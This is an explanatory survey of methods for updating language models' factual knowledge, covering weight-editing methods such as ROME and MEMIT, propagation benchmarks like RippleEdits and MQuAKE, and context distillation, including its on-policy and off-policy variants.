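# Teaching language models new facts and their consequences through distillation and synthetic training text

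## Why a model can learn a new fact and miss its consequences

A language model is a program that predicts text using its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set by training. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next token, which may be a fragment of a word), and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more likely. The weights come to hold facts this way, without anyone entering them one by one, because facts help the model predict how a sentence such as "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" continues.

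A model's weights stay fixed after training, so its knowledge becomes outdated as the world changes. Developers can train a new model from scratch, which is expensive. They can also put the new facts into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request, and rely on in-context learning, which does not change the weights. Or they can change the existing model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of text. Researchers call this continued pretraining when the text consists of plain documents and the method is the same as in the original training.

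A model whose weights have been trained on one new fact will often repeat that fact correctly but still answer related questions as it did before training. Propagation, which means extending a learned fact to the other statements that follow from it, has proved much harder to achieve than repetition.

### One new prime minister

*MQuAKE* by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), a test of knowledge updates, includes an example in which the United Kingdom's prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. (The test compares database snapshots from April 2021 and April 2023, so it omits Liz Truss's seven weeks in office.) Suppose the training text contains the single sentence "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak." A model that had fully learned this fact would answer as follows.

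| Kind of question | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Who heads the United Kingdom's government? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Alias | Who is the prime minister of Britain? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Reversal | Of which country is Rishi Sunak prime minister? | None | The United Kingdom |
| Two-step | Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
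| Unrelated | Who is the president of France? | Emmanuel Macron | Emmanuel Macron |

Answering the two-step question requires the name of Sunak's wife, which the new sentence does not contain. If the model never learned her name, no method of teaching the new fact can produce the right answer, and a test that ignores this will count a gap in the model's knowledge as a failure of the method. Other consequences are only probable. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of what Rishi Sunak might do tomorrow. In this literature, "implication" covers both certain and very probable consequences.

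Padmanabhan and colleagues measure propagation on probe sentences that depend on the new fact. They use accuracy for multiple-choice probes and the fall in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the true continuation, for the rest. They measure specificity, the degree to which an update leaves unrelated answers unchanged, in the same way on sentences about other things.

### Computing the change directly

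One family of methods calculates changes to a few chosen weights. These local weight edits treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak). The approach is based on a tracing experiment by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the internal representation of the subject so that "Seattle" became unlikely, and then restored single internal states to see which brought the answer back. Apart from states right before the output, those with the largest effect were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The effect there came mainly from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time.

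Meng and colleagues therefore treated one weight matrix W in such a block as a lookup table. A vector k representing the subject goes in, and a vector v = Wk carrying stored properties of the subject comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method ROME records the subject's key k₁, searches for a value v₁ that would make the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁).

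Multiplying out gives Ŵk₁ = v₁ exactly. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text and is meant to keep the disturbance to other stored facts small.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) present in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J) and inserts thousands of facts together. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, falling from 27.0% before editing to 26.6%. Both scores are low because GPT-J could not answer most of those questions in the first place.

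In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) constrain each edit to try to protect the model's existing knowledge. They collect the keys of 100,000 Wikidata-style facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and multiply the planned weight change Δ by a projection P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. The output for those keys therefore stays the same, (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, up to a small numerical tolerance. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer outranked the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But specificity on closely related subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so protecting the sampled keys does not protect everything near an edit. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same editing scores. They found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and worse after about 5,000, with uneven results on newer model families.

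None of these calculations includes a term for the new fact's consequences. The equation determines the matrix's output when the subject is the United Kingdom, but not what happens when the question begins with Rishi Sunak, or whether later layers can use the new value to find his wife.

### Three tests of propagation

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the benchmark RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database of subject–relation–object facts. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six types of query then probe the surroundings of the edit:

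- **Logical generalisation:** Carminowe's sibling must now be Prince, because the relation is symmetric.
- **Compositionality I:** the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's. The chain continues from the new object.
- **Compositionality II:** the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe. The chain arrives at Prince from another subject.
- **Subject aliasing:** Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling.
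- **Preservation:** Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. (The released data use the label "forgetfulness".)
- **Relation specificity:** Prince's mother is still the same person.

The first four types measure propagation, and the last two measure specificity. The paper's breakdown lists 4,000 edits, but its abstract gives the total as 5,000. Half of the 4,000 are recent additions to Wikidata, and half are false facts made up for the test. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 queries.

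Later users found two flaws. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) reports that the answer appears word for word in the edited sentence for 31.9% of its test questions, so a model can pass those by copying. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that many queries rely on a linking fact from Wikidata that the model may lack or have learned differently. If the model places a university in the wrong city, it will also give the wrong city for a person who graduated from there, however well it reasons.

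MQuAKE keeps only chains in which GPT-J can recall each individual fact, including the linking facts. Each question chains two to four facts. In one item, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered in. The answer should change from Emeryville, where Pixar is, to Beijing. Each item has three phrasings of the question, and the model succeeds if it answers any of them correctly.

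Even so, after MEMIT edited GPT-J, the model recalled 96.2% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the chained questions. Before the edits, it had answered 40.5% of the original versions. It failed most of these even though it could recall every fact involved, so part of the difficulty is chaining itself. But the edits caused the fall from 40.5% to 7.0%, and prompting the edited model to write out its steps raised the score only to 11.8%. A chain can also fail at different steps, so *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) sorts two-step MQuAKE questions by whether the edited fact comes first, as in the question about the prime minister's spouse, or second.

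The third test concerns only the order in which a fact is stated. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on short sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, phrased each fact 30 ways, and then tested the models in both directions. When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model correctly completed 96.7% of held-out prompts that gave the description and asked for the name. On the same facts, it scored 0.1% when given the name and asked for the description.

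When models were trained on facts with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of...") and then given the description, they assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. So even their probabilities showed no sign of the reversed fact. This held for models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Adding more paraphrases, using a larger dataset, or including extra examples that showed other facts in both orders did not help.

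### The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

Berglund and colleagues also put the sentence in the prompt and asked for its reversal. Nearly every GPT-3 model then scored 100%. This version of the task is easy because the model only has to pick the answer out of the prompt.

In a harder comparison, Liu and colleagues wrote short stories about invented people. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. One question asked for the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. The story does not mention the dollar, so the model has to combine the new fact with an old one. The untouched model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, got 91.2% of the old facts right when tested on them separately. On the combined questions, it scored 63.1% with the story in the prompt and 8.0% without it. Continued pretraining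 on the story raised the score from 8.0% to 12.0%, and MEMIT raised it to 16.0%.

In the same researchers' results on RippleEdits, training on a new fact helped a model repeat it but not infer its consequences. Continued pretraining of a small Llama model on the edited sentence raised accuracy from 11.6% to 76.0% on propagation questions whose answer appears in that sentence, but accuracy on the other propagation questions fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. When the sentence was in the prompt instead, accuracy was lower than with training for the first group of questions (36.7%) but higher for the second (22.4%).

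Models usually draw the consequences of a fact when it is in the prompt, but often miss them after training on the same fact. The methods of this field are based on this observation. Putting a fact in the prompt does not always work, however, as the 22.4% figure shows. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) likewise reports better generalisation from the prompt only in some cases.

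The reason for this difference is less settled. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" changes the weights so that B becomes more likely after A, and that this may add information about B to the model's representation of A. That step gives no training signal for the link from B to A, which would only help predict some future sentence. When the fact is in the prompt, however, both names are present while the model computes its answer. The training objective also seems to matter. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports scores on a reversal task of about 80% for GLM, which has a different pretraining objective, and 0% for Llama.

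### Two remedies and two separate choices

If a model can infer a fact's consequences when the fact is in its prompt, its outputs can serve as training material. Padmanabhan and colleagues use context distillation, in which a teacher with the new fact in its prompt predicts each next word of some passages, and a student without the fact learns to give the same probabilities. The other remedy is to write the consequences down and train on them as ordinary text, such as a sentence about Akshata Murty as the prime minister's wife. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* does this with inferences that a model makes in context. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, apply a mechanical version, training on every string both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, and report far better results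 on reversal tasks.

Comparisons between such methods and local edits tend to vary two things at once, the text (or list of facts) the model is to learn and the weights that may change. Dong and colleagues' experiment varies them separately. They mined rules from Wikidata, such as that the first lady of the United States is the president's spouse, and had the model itself fill in the facts that each edit implied. Then they inserted either the edited fact alone or the edited fact with the implied ones, using several ways of changing the weights, including LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Accuracy on logical generalisation with Llama 3 8B was as follows.

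| How the weights change | Edited fact alone | With derived facts |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.6% | 58.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 19.2% | 65.5% |
| LoRA | 23.7% | 65.7% |

Adding the derived facts raises scores by at least 40 points in every row, while the choice of weights changes them by at most seven. But the rules target the relations that RippleEdits tests, so the inserted facts probably included many of the tested answers, and the gain may not reflect any inference by the edited model.

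The choice of update can also matter. Liu and colleagues first train a second network, on thousands of other examples, to reshape the weight change so that the model answers joined questions correctly. With this network, their method reaches 64.0% on those questions, even though the update itself uses only the bare story. The score drops to 17.7% when both the relations and the real-world entities are new to the second network.

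## Distilling an entity's definition into the weights

Context distillation is older than its use for new facts. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic to free up space in the prompt. They had written about 4,600 words of sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and their models behaved better with this text in the prompt. But the text took up room in every request. So they trained a copy of the model to predict without the text as the original did with it, by minimising

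L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

Here C is the fixed text, X is ordinary text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy being trained. D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are equal.

Fine-tuning directly on C makes texts like C more likely, whereas putting C in the prompt makes the model continue from C. Askell and colleagues show this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its prompt, a model gives 64 a very high probability as the next item. After fine-tuning on the list, the model does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text. The same difference applies to a sentence that defines a new product.

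In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) extended the technique to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In an appendix, they tried it on 34 false facts with an 11-billion-parameter model. The share of paraphrased prompts on which the model preferred the new answer rose from 34% to 79%, but the share of neighbouring facts it got right fell from 80% to 48%. A year later, Padmanabhan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier use of distillation for knowledge editing, but they overlooked this appendix. They contributed a procedure that starts from a single defining sentence, and a test of whether the student could do more with the sentence than repeat it.

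### The algorithm

For example, the entity Intel Arc has the definition "Intel Arc is a brand of graphics processing units designed by Intel." The procedure has five steps.

1. A generator model receives the definition and writes five continuations of at most 40 tokens each. The generator is either GPT-3.5 or the model that is due for the update. If a continuation lacks the entity's name, the researchers put the name in front. The five continuations form the transfer set.
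2. The researchers make two copies of the model. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and the student's weights change.
3. The teacher processes the definition followed by a continuation. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token.
4. The student processes the continuation alone and does the same.
5. The training procedure compares the two sets of probabilities at every position after the entity's name and adjusts the student to bring them closer.

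The two smaller models in the experiments went through each continuation five times, and the largest went through each three times. For a definition d and a continuation c of |c| tokens, in which the entity's name ends at token ℓ, the loss is

L = 1/(|c| − ℓ) · Σ_{j=ℓ+1}^{|c|} D_KL(p_T(· | d, c_{<j}) ‖ p_S(· | c_{<j})),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's distributions, c_{<j} is the part of the continuation before token j, and D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_w p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)), summed over every word w in the vocabulary.

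The sum leaves out everything up to the end of the name because the student's input does not identify the entity until then. Suppose a continuation begins "Reviewers in 2022 compared Intel Arc with". The teacher's prompt contains the definition, so the teacher gives extra probability to words about Intel and graphics from the first position. A student trained to match this would learn to favour such words at the start of any sentence, which would damage specificity. After the name, the student can learn to associate the change in probabilities with "Intel Arc".

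To see what the loss does at one position, imagine a vocabulary of three words. After "Intel Arc is a", the teacher gives "graphics" 0.7, "company" 0.2 and "new" 0.1. The student, without the definition, gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 1.362 − 0.220 − 0.110 ≈ 1.03 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The resulting push on each word's raw score is the teacher's probability minus the student's: +0.6 for "graphics", −0.4 for "company" and −0.2 for "new". If the two distributions were equal, every logarithm would be ln 1 = 0, and there would be neither loss nor push. Only positions where the definition changes the prediction therefore drive any learning.

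Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text uses only the actual next word as its target. If the continuation reads "Intel Arc is a company", fine-tuning raises the probability of "company" and lowers that of "graphics". Distillation raises the probability of "graphics" even though the word isn't in the text.

The difference between distillation and fine-tuning matters because small models write continuations full of errors. NewJeans is a South Korean girl group from 2022, but GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, dated its formation to 2013 in one continuation and its debut to November 2007 in another. Fine-tuning on these continuations would train the wrong dates into the weights. Distillation changes a date's probability only to the extent that the definition makes the date more or less likely, so a definition that gives no date should change that probability little.

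Padmanabhan and colleagues also divided both models' raw scores by a temperature of 2 before computing the probabilities. This flattens the distributions, so that less likely words count for more. In the example, the teacher's probabilities become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the loss falls to 0.27 nats.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. Here the teacher's probabilities weight the sum, so a word adds a lot to the loss if its probability is high under the teacher and low under the student. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, found that the opposite order, with text written by the student, transferred very few new facts, and that switching to the order used here restored much of the transfer. Researchers still disagree about whether the student should write the training text at all. *Adaptive-Policy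 Distillation* (2026) reports consistently weaker learning of documents from the student's own text, while Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, found slower learning but a better final result on new Wikipedia facts.

### Two tests based on definitions

Both tests come from *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include everyone who wrote the distillation paper. Each test gives the model one definition and then has it complete other sentences about the same entity.

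| Test | What the definition states | Sentence to complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity Inferences | *Dracula* is a horror television series | *Dracula* makes me feel ... | scared |
| Entity Inferences | Cyclone Niran hit northeastern Australia | Cyclone Niran left widespread damage in ... | Australia |
| ECBD | The Mosquito Fire was a large wildfire in California | Officials list its cause as under ... | investigation |
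| ECBD | The Padma Bridge is a road and rail bridge in Bangladesh | Toll income set a record on the sixth day after the bridge opened to ... | traffic |

Entity Inferences has 170 multiple-choice questions about 85 television shows, natural disasters and invented people. Onoe and colleagues wrote the questions by hand to be easy to answer given the entity's definition. Some test facts stated in the definition, and others require common sense, such as knowing that people watch television shows. The correct answer appears in the definition for 92 of the 170 questions.

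Entity Cloze By Date (ECBD) uses sentences from Wikipedia with a phrase removed. It sorts entities by when they came into existence, so that researchers can choose ones newer than a model's training data. An entity's definition is the first sentence of its Wikipedia article. Padmanabhan and colleagues used 1,000 sentences about 153 entities from 2022, and only 29 of the missing phrases appear in the definition. Models are scored by their perplexity on the missing phrase. A perplexity of 31 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 31 equally likely tokens. Many of the answers do not follow from the definition, so even an ideal learner would have fairly high perplexity.

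Onoe and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on an entity's definition helped mostly when it contained the answer. On ECBD entities from 2020 and 2021, fine-tuning lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity only from 38.8 to 36.8, and longer training made perplexity worse. On a subset whose answers appeared word for word in the definition, it fell from 21.1 to 12.1. Putting the definition in the prompt instead lowered perplexity on the full test set to 22.5.

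### What distillation gained

The table below shows GPT-Neo's results on both tests. The specificity columns give accuracy on questions about other entities (Entity Inferences) and perplexity on 40 sentences about well-known entities (ECBD).

| Method | Entity Inferences | Specificity | ECBD perplexity | Specificity (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 34.1% | 34.1% | 31.0 | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 18.3% | 28.5 | 26.0 |
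| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 66.5% | 28.8% | 28.9 | 26.1 |
| Distillation, GPT-Neo's own continuations | 61.8% | 32.6% | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9% | 32.5% | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% | 21.9 | 26.1 |

On Entity Inferences, fine-tuning on the definition raised accuracy by almost 24 points but nearly halved specificity, the accuracy on questions about other entities. Distillation raised accuracy more and lowered specificity by only 1.6 points. Fine-tuning on both the definition and the continuations scored highest, at 66.5% against 65.9% for distillation, a difference of one question out of 170. It lowered specificity by 5.3 points.

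The ranking differed for GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Distillation reached 65.3% with GPT-3.5's continuations but 58.2% with GPT2-XL's own, less than the 62.9% from fine-tuning on the definition. However, fine-tuning on the definition lowered specificity by 8.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for distillation with GPT2-XL's own continuations.

On Entity Inferences, a distilled GPT-Neo beat the same model with the definition in its prompt, which is surprising because the prompted model was its teacher. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's continuations added information beyond the definition. This is plausible because some of the shows and disasters in Entity Inferences date from before GPT-3.5's training cut-off of June 2021. The ECBD entities are all from 2022, so GPT-3.5 could not have seen them in training. On ECBD, its continuations helped only slightly more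 than GPT-Neo's own, and putting the definition in the prompt still worked much better than distillation.

ECBD is therefore the better test of the method, and distillation's advantage over fine-tuning is clearer there. Putting the definition in the prompt lowered perplexity by 9.1 points. Distillation lowered it by 5.7 points, or 63% as much, and fine-tuning on the definition achieved 27% as much. With Llama 2 7B, perplexity started at 8.6. It fell to 7.2 with the definition in the prompt and to 7.8 after distillation, but rose to 9.0 after fine-tuning on the definition. Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the definition was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

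The comparison with fine-tuning on the continuations is harder to interpret. In that baseline, the model trained first on the definition and then on each continuation with the definition in its prompt. It could predict many of the words from the prompt, which weakened the training signal for storing the definition in its weights. Fine-tuning on the continuations alone would show more directly how much the distillation loss contributes, but Padmanabhan and colleagues do not report that experiment.

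Distillation also helped with entities that appeared in the model's pretraining data, such as SpaceX and Eminem. It lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity on sentences about them from 37.0 to 34.5, while fine-tuning on the definition lowered it to 36.6. GPT-Neo itself generated the continuations, so the method can apparently strengthen knowledge that a model already has. But neither test requires the model to combine several facts, and training on continuations later did poorly on MQuAKE questions that do.

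### Where the knowledge comes from

The student could have learned from the words of the continuations or from the teacher's probabilities. To separate the two, Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced either the definition or the transfer set with material about other entities. They used GPT-Neo, whose perplexity on ECBD was 31.0 without any update.

| Definition in the teacher's prompt | Transfer set | ECBD perplexity | Change |
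|---|---|---|---|
| Another entity's | Correct | 33.6 | +2.6 |
| Correct | Other entities' | 28.9 | −2.1 |
| Correct | Other entities', with the correct name in front | 26.7 | −4.3 |
| Correct | Correct | 25.3 | −5.7 |

The student became worse at predicting sentences about the entity when the definition was wrong, even though its training text was about that entity. With the right definition, it improved even when the training text was about something else. Putting the entity's name in front of these unrelated sentences produced three quarters of the full gain.

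In the third case, the student trained on text with no information about the entity, such as "Intel Arc" followed by a sentence about a wildfire. But the teacher has the definition in its prompt, so at many positions it gives slightly more probability to words like "graphics" or "Intel" than it otherwise would. The student learns to make the same adjustment after the name "Intel Arc". It therefore learns about the entity from the teacher's probabilities for words that do not appear in the text.

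Experiments on other kinds of network support this. In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) passed on what an image classifier had learned to a student using unrelated pictures and even random noise, provided that the teacher's answers covered the classes evenly. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teachers memorised a set of inputs and labels, and students trained on the teachers' probabilities for only some of the inputs. The students also picked up some information about the pairs they had not trained on.

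The second row, with unrelated text and no name, needs a different explanation, because nothing in the student's input identifies the entity. The model may have become more likely to produce words related to the definition in any context. Perplexity on unrelated sentences rose from 26.1 to 26.6 in this case, which is consistent with that explanation. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the result, 28.9, as better than fine-tuning, but their figure for fine-tuning on the definition is slightly lower, at 28.5.

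Correct continuations still lowered perplexity by 1.4 points more than unrelated ones that contained the name. This may understate their value, since the unrelated sets held ten different sentences, the usual sets held five, and variety also lowers perplexity. In a separate experiment with ten updates in total, repeating one continuation ten times gave a perplexity of 25.3, while ten different continuations gave 23.5. Two different continuations were enough for most of that gain.

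The ablations also indicate that the student learned more than how to write like Wikipedia. If it had learned only the style, the wrong definition should not have hurt its performance, and its perplexity on unrelated Wikipedia sentences should have fallen by much more than half a point.

These results are weaker evidence that the student learned consequences of the definition. Padmanabhan and colleagues looked at which words in the continuations became more likely when the definition was in the prompt. Words copied from the definition usually gained the most probability. Some words that only follow from it also became more likely, such as "Dhaka" when the definition mentioned Bangladesh, while "asset", an unrelated word, barely changed. So the student's training signal includes some inferences but comes mostly from the definition's own words. After distillation, the student also gave the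 definition a much higher probability, although it had never trained on that sentence.

Lower perplexity on ECBD can come from inference or from a loose association with the entity's topic. A student that had learned only that Intel Arc has to do with computers would give "driver" a higher probability than "river" in a sentence about it. Copying can explain very little of the gain, because so few answers appear in the definition. But perplexity does not show how much of the rest comes from topic association rather than inference.

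### Many entities at once, and false facts

To update several entities together, Padmanabhan and colleagues pooled the entities' transfer sets, shuffled the continuations and trained one student on all of them. They tried this with 10 to 150 entities. Most of the benefit remained at 150, although GPT-Neo, unlike GPT2-XL, lost some specificity. MEMIT made perplexity worse when used to update more than 25 entities.

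MEMIT handled far more facts in its original tests, so its low limit here probably reflects the format, since the researchers had to cut whole sentences into a subject, a relation and an object. The experiment used 150 entities, the most the dataset allowed, so it doesn't show what would happen with thousands.

Distillation did worse on CounterFact, a set of false statements that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. A typical item says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the model then rates Rome as more likely than Paris, and the paraphrase score is the same share when the prompt is reworded. The neighbourhood score measures whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris. The stricter version used here puts the false statement before the question about the Louvre. The results for 150 items with GPT2-XL were as follows.

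| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 19.3 | 23.7 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 92.0 | 10.5 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.3 | 42.7 | 40.9 | 51.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 95.3 | 13.8 | 32.3 |
| Distillation | 79.3 | 68.0 | 22.8 | 42.2 |

Distillation failed to install about a fifth of the false facts, while every other method installed nearly all of them. It also lowered the neighbourhood score from 53.7 to 22.8, although it had done little harm to other answers on the two definition tests. Its overall score was still higher than ROME's, but fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight may move scored higher than both.

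Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that blatantly false statements may disturb a model more than true statements about new entities. The teacher may also be part of the problem, since a student copies its teacher's mistakes. Snell and colleagues report in their appendix that the teacher scored 80% on neighbouring facts without the false fact in its prompt and 58% with it. The student ended at 48%. GPT-3 scored 75% with the same kind of prompt, so a more capable model might make a better teacher for false facts.

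### Larger and later models

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested only three models, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and ran Entity Inferences only on the two smaller ones. None of the three had gone through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

The first author returned to the method three years later. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) compared the 2023 method with fine-tuning and a new variant, DiSC, on four post-trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One of their two datasets consists of 5,000 synthetic news passages about changes in the world, with multiple-choice questions that mainly test memory of the passages. To make the comparison fair, they selected, for each method, the training run that learned most while losing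 no more than about five points each on instruction following, mathematics and coding.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | 2023 method | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.5% | 36.3% | 32.1% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1% | 33.9% | 35.8% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3% | 32.6% | 28.3% | 37.4% |

The 2023 method beat fine-tuning for two of the four models on the news passages, and in four of eight cases when the second dataset, of biomedical documents, is included. Its advantage in learning new knowledge was much less consistent than on ECBD, but it did protect other abilities. Without the five-point limit, fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on the news passages lowered its mathematics score from 49.9% to 24.5%, while the 2023 method kept it at 49.2%.

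DiSC keeps the teacher, the student and the KL loss but drops the generated continuations. It cuts each document at several sentence boundaries. At each cut, the teacher has all the earlier sentences in its prompt, and the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the next sentence without seeing those earlier sentences. The document itself serves as the transfer set, so no model has to generate one before training.

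## Whose text to distil on

DiSC and the 2023 method both train the student off-policy, on text from another source: either the document or continuations written before training began. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the student. In on-policy training, the student writes the text without the new information in its prompt, and the teacher, which has the information in its prompt, gives its probabilities for the next token at each position.

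*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) reported that on-policy distillation taught a model new facts better than fine-tuning did. A later paper, *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, reported that on-policy distillation taught facts worse than either fine-tuning or off-policy distillation. Besides differing in whose text they use, the two papers also use opposite directions of the KL divergence and put different things in the teacher's prompt. These differences explain much of the disagreement.

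### The two objectives

Let x be a question, d a document with the new facts and y an answer. The teacher's distribution at position t is p_T(· | d, x, y_{<t}), and the student's is p_S(· | x, y_{<t}). The usual forms of the two objectives are

Off-policy: L = E_{y∼p_T} Σₜ D_KL(p_T(· | d, x, y_{<t}) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_{<t}))

On-policy: L = E_{y∼p_S} Σₜ D_KL(p_S(· | x, y_{<t}) ‖ p_T(· | d, x, y_{<t})),

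where E is the average over answers written by the teacher or by the student. When the teacher's distribution comes first, as in the 2023 method, the divergence is called forward KL. When the student's comes first, it is called reverse KL, and it is large when the student favours a word that the teacher considers unlikely. Researchers usually pair forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's, but any combination is possible.

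One argument for on-policy training is that a model in use has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. A student trained only on the teacher's correct answers has never had to continue after an error, such as naming the wrong region for an earthquake, so one error can lead to more. On-policy training includes these situations, and the teacher's probabilities show the student how to recover.

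The other argument is that on-policy training causes less forgetting, because the student trains on text it already tends to write. On a tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a teacher with a worked example in its prompt stayed within 0.68 nats of the original model, while a model fine-tuned on the examples moved 1.26 nats away. When they taught a model three skills in turn, on-policy distillation preserved the earlier skills and fine-tuning did not.

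### A name the student almost never writes

New facts are harder for on-policy training than skills are. Suppose that the next token should begin an unfamiliar name. The teacher gives this token a probability q = 0.9, and the student gives it s = 0.000001. For simplicity, let a single wrong token have all the remaining probability in both distributions. The upward push on the right token's raw score is then

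Forward KL: q − s ≈ 0.9

Reverse KL: s · (D_KL(p_S ‖ p_T) − ln(s/q)) ≈ 0.000001 × (2.3 + 13.7) = 0.000016.

Forward KL pushes more than 50,000 times harder. The factor s in the reverse formula shrinks the push close to zero for words to which the student gives low probability, and these are the words it has to learn in a new fact. Reverse KL still has its minimum where the two distributions match, but the student approaches it slowly.

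The loss can use either the whole vocabulary or only the token that the student sampled. With only the sampled token, the student gets direct information about the right name about once in a million attempts. With the whole vocabulary, the loss includes the teacher's probability of 0.9 for that name whatever the student writes. Combined with forward KL, this lets the student learn the first token of a name it has never written. With reverse KL, using the whole vocabulary only reduces the noise, and the average push toward the right name is still 0.000016.

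Longer answers are harder to learn from the student's own text, even with forward KL over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the answer is ABCD and the student writes X first. The remaining positions then train it to continue from X, which does not help it continue from A, AB or ABC. The student has to learn to write A before it can be trained on B in the right context, and so on through the answer. The teacher's text has all four tokens in the right context from the start.

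An experiment in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* tests these two obstacles separately. A document assigns random codes to 64 keys, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model must learn to give each code without the document. With easy codes, forward KL reached its best score within 100 training steps, while reverse KL was still improving at step 400. Both results held regardless of who wrote the text. The source of the text mattered when the codes were long. With forward KL, the model learned 23-token codes from on-policy training but failed to learn 64-token codes that were about as improbable overall as the 23-token ones. It still learned the 64-token codes well from off-policy training.

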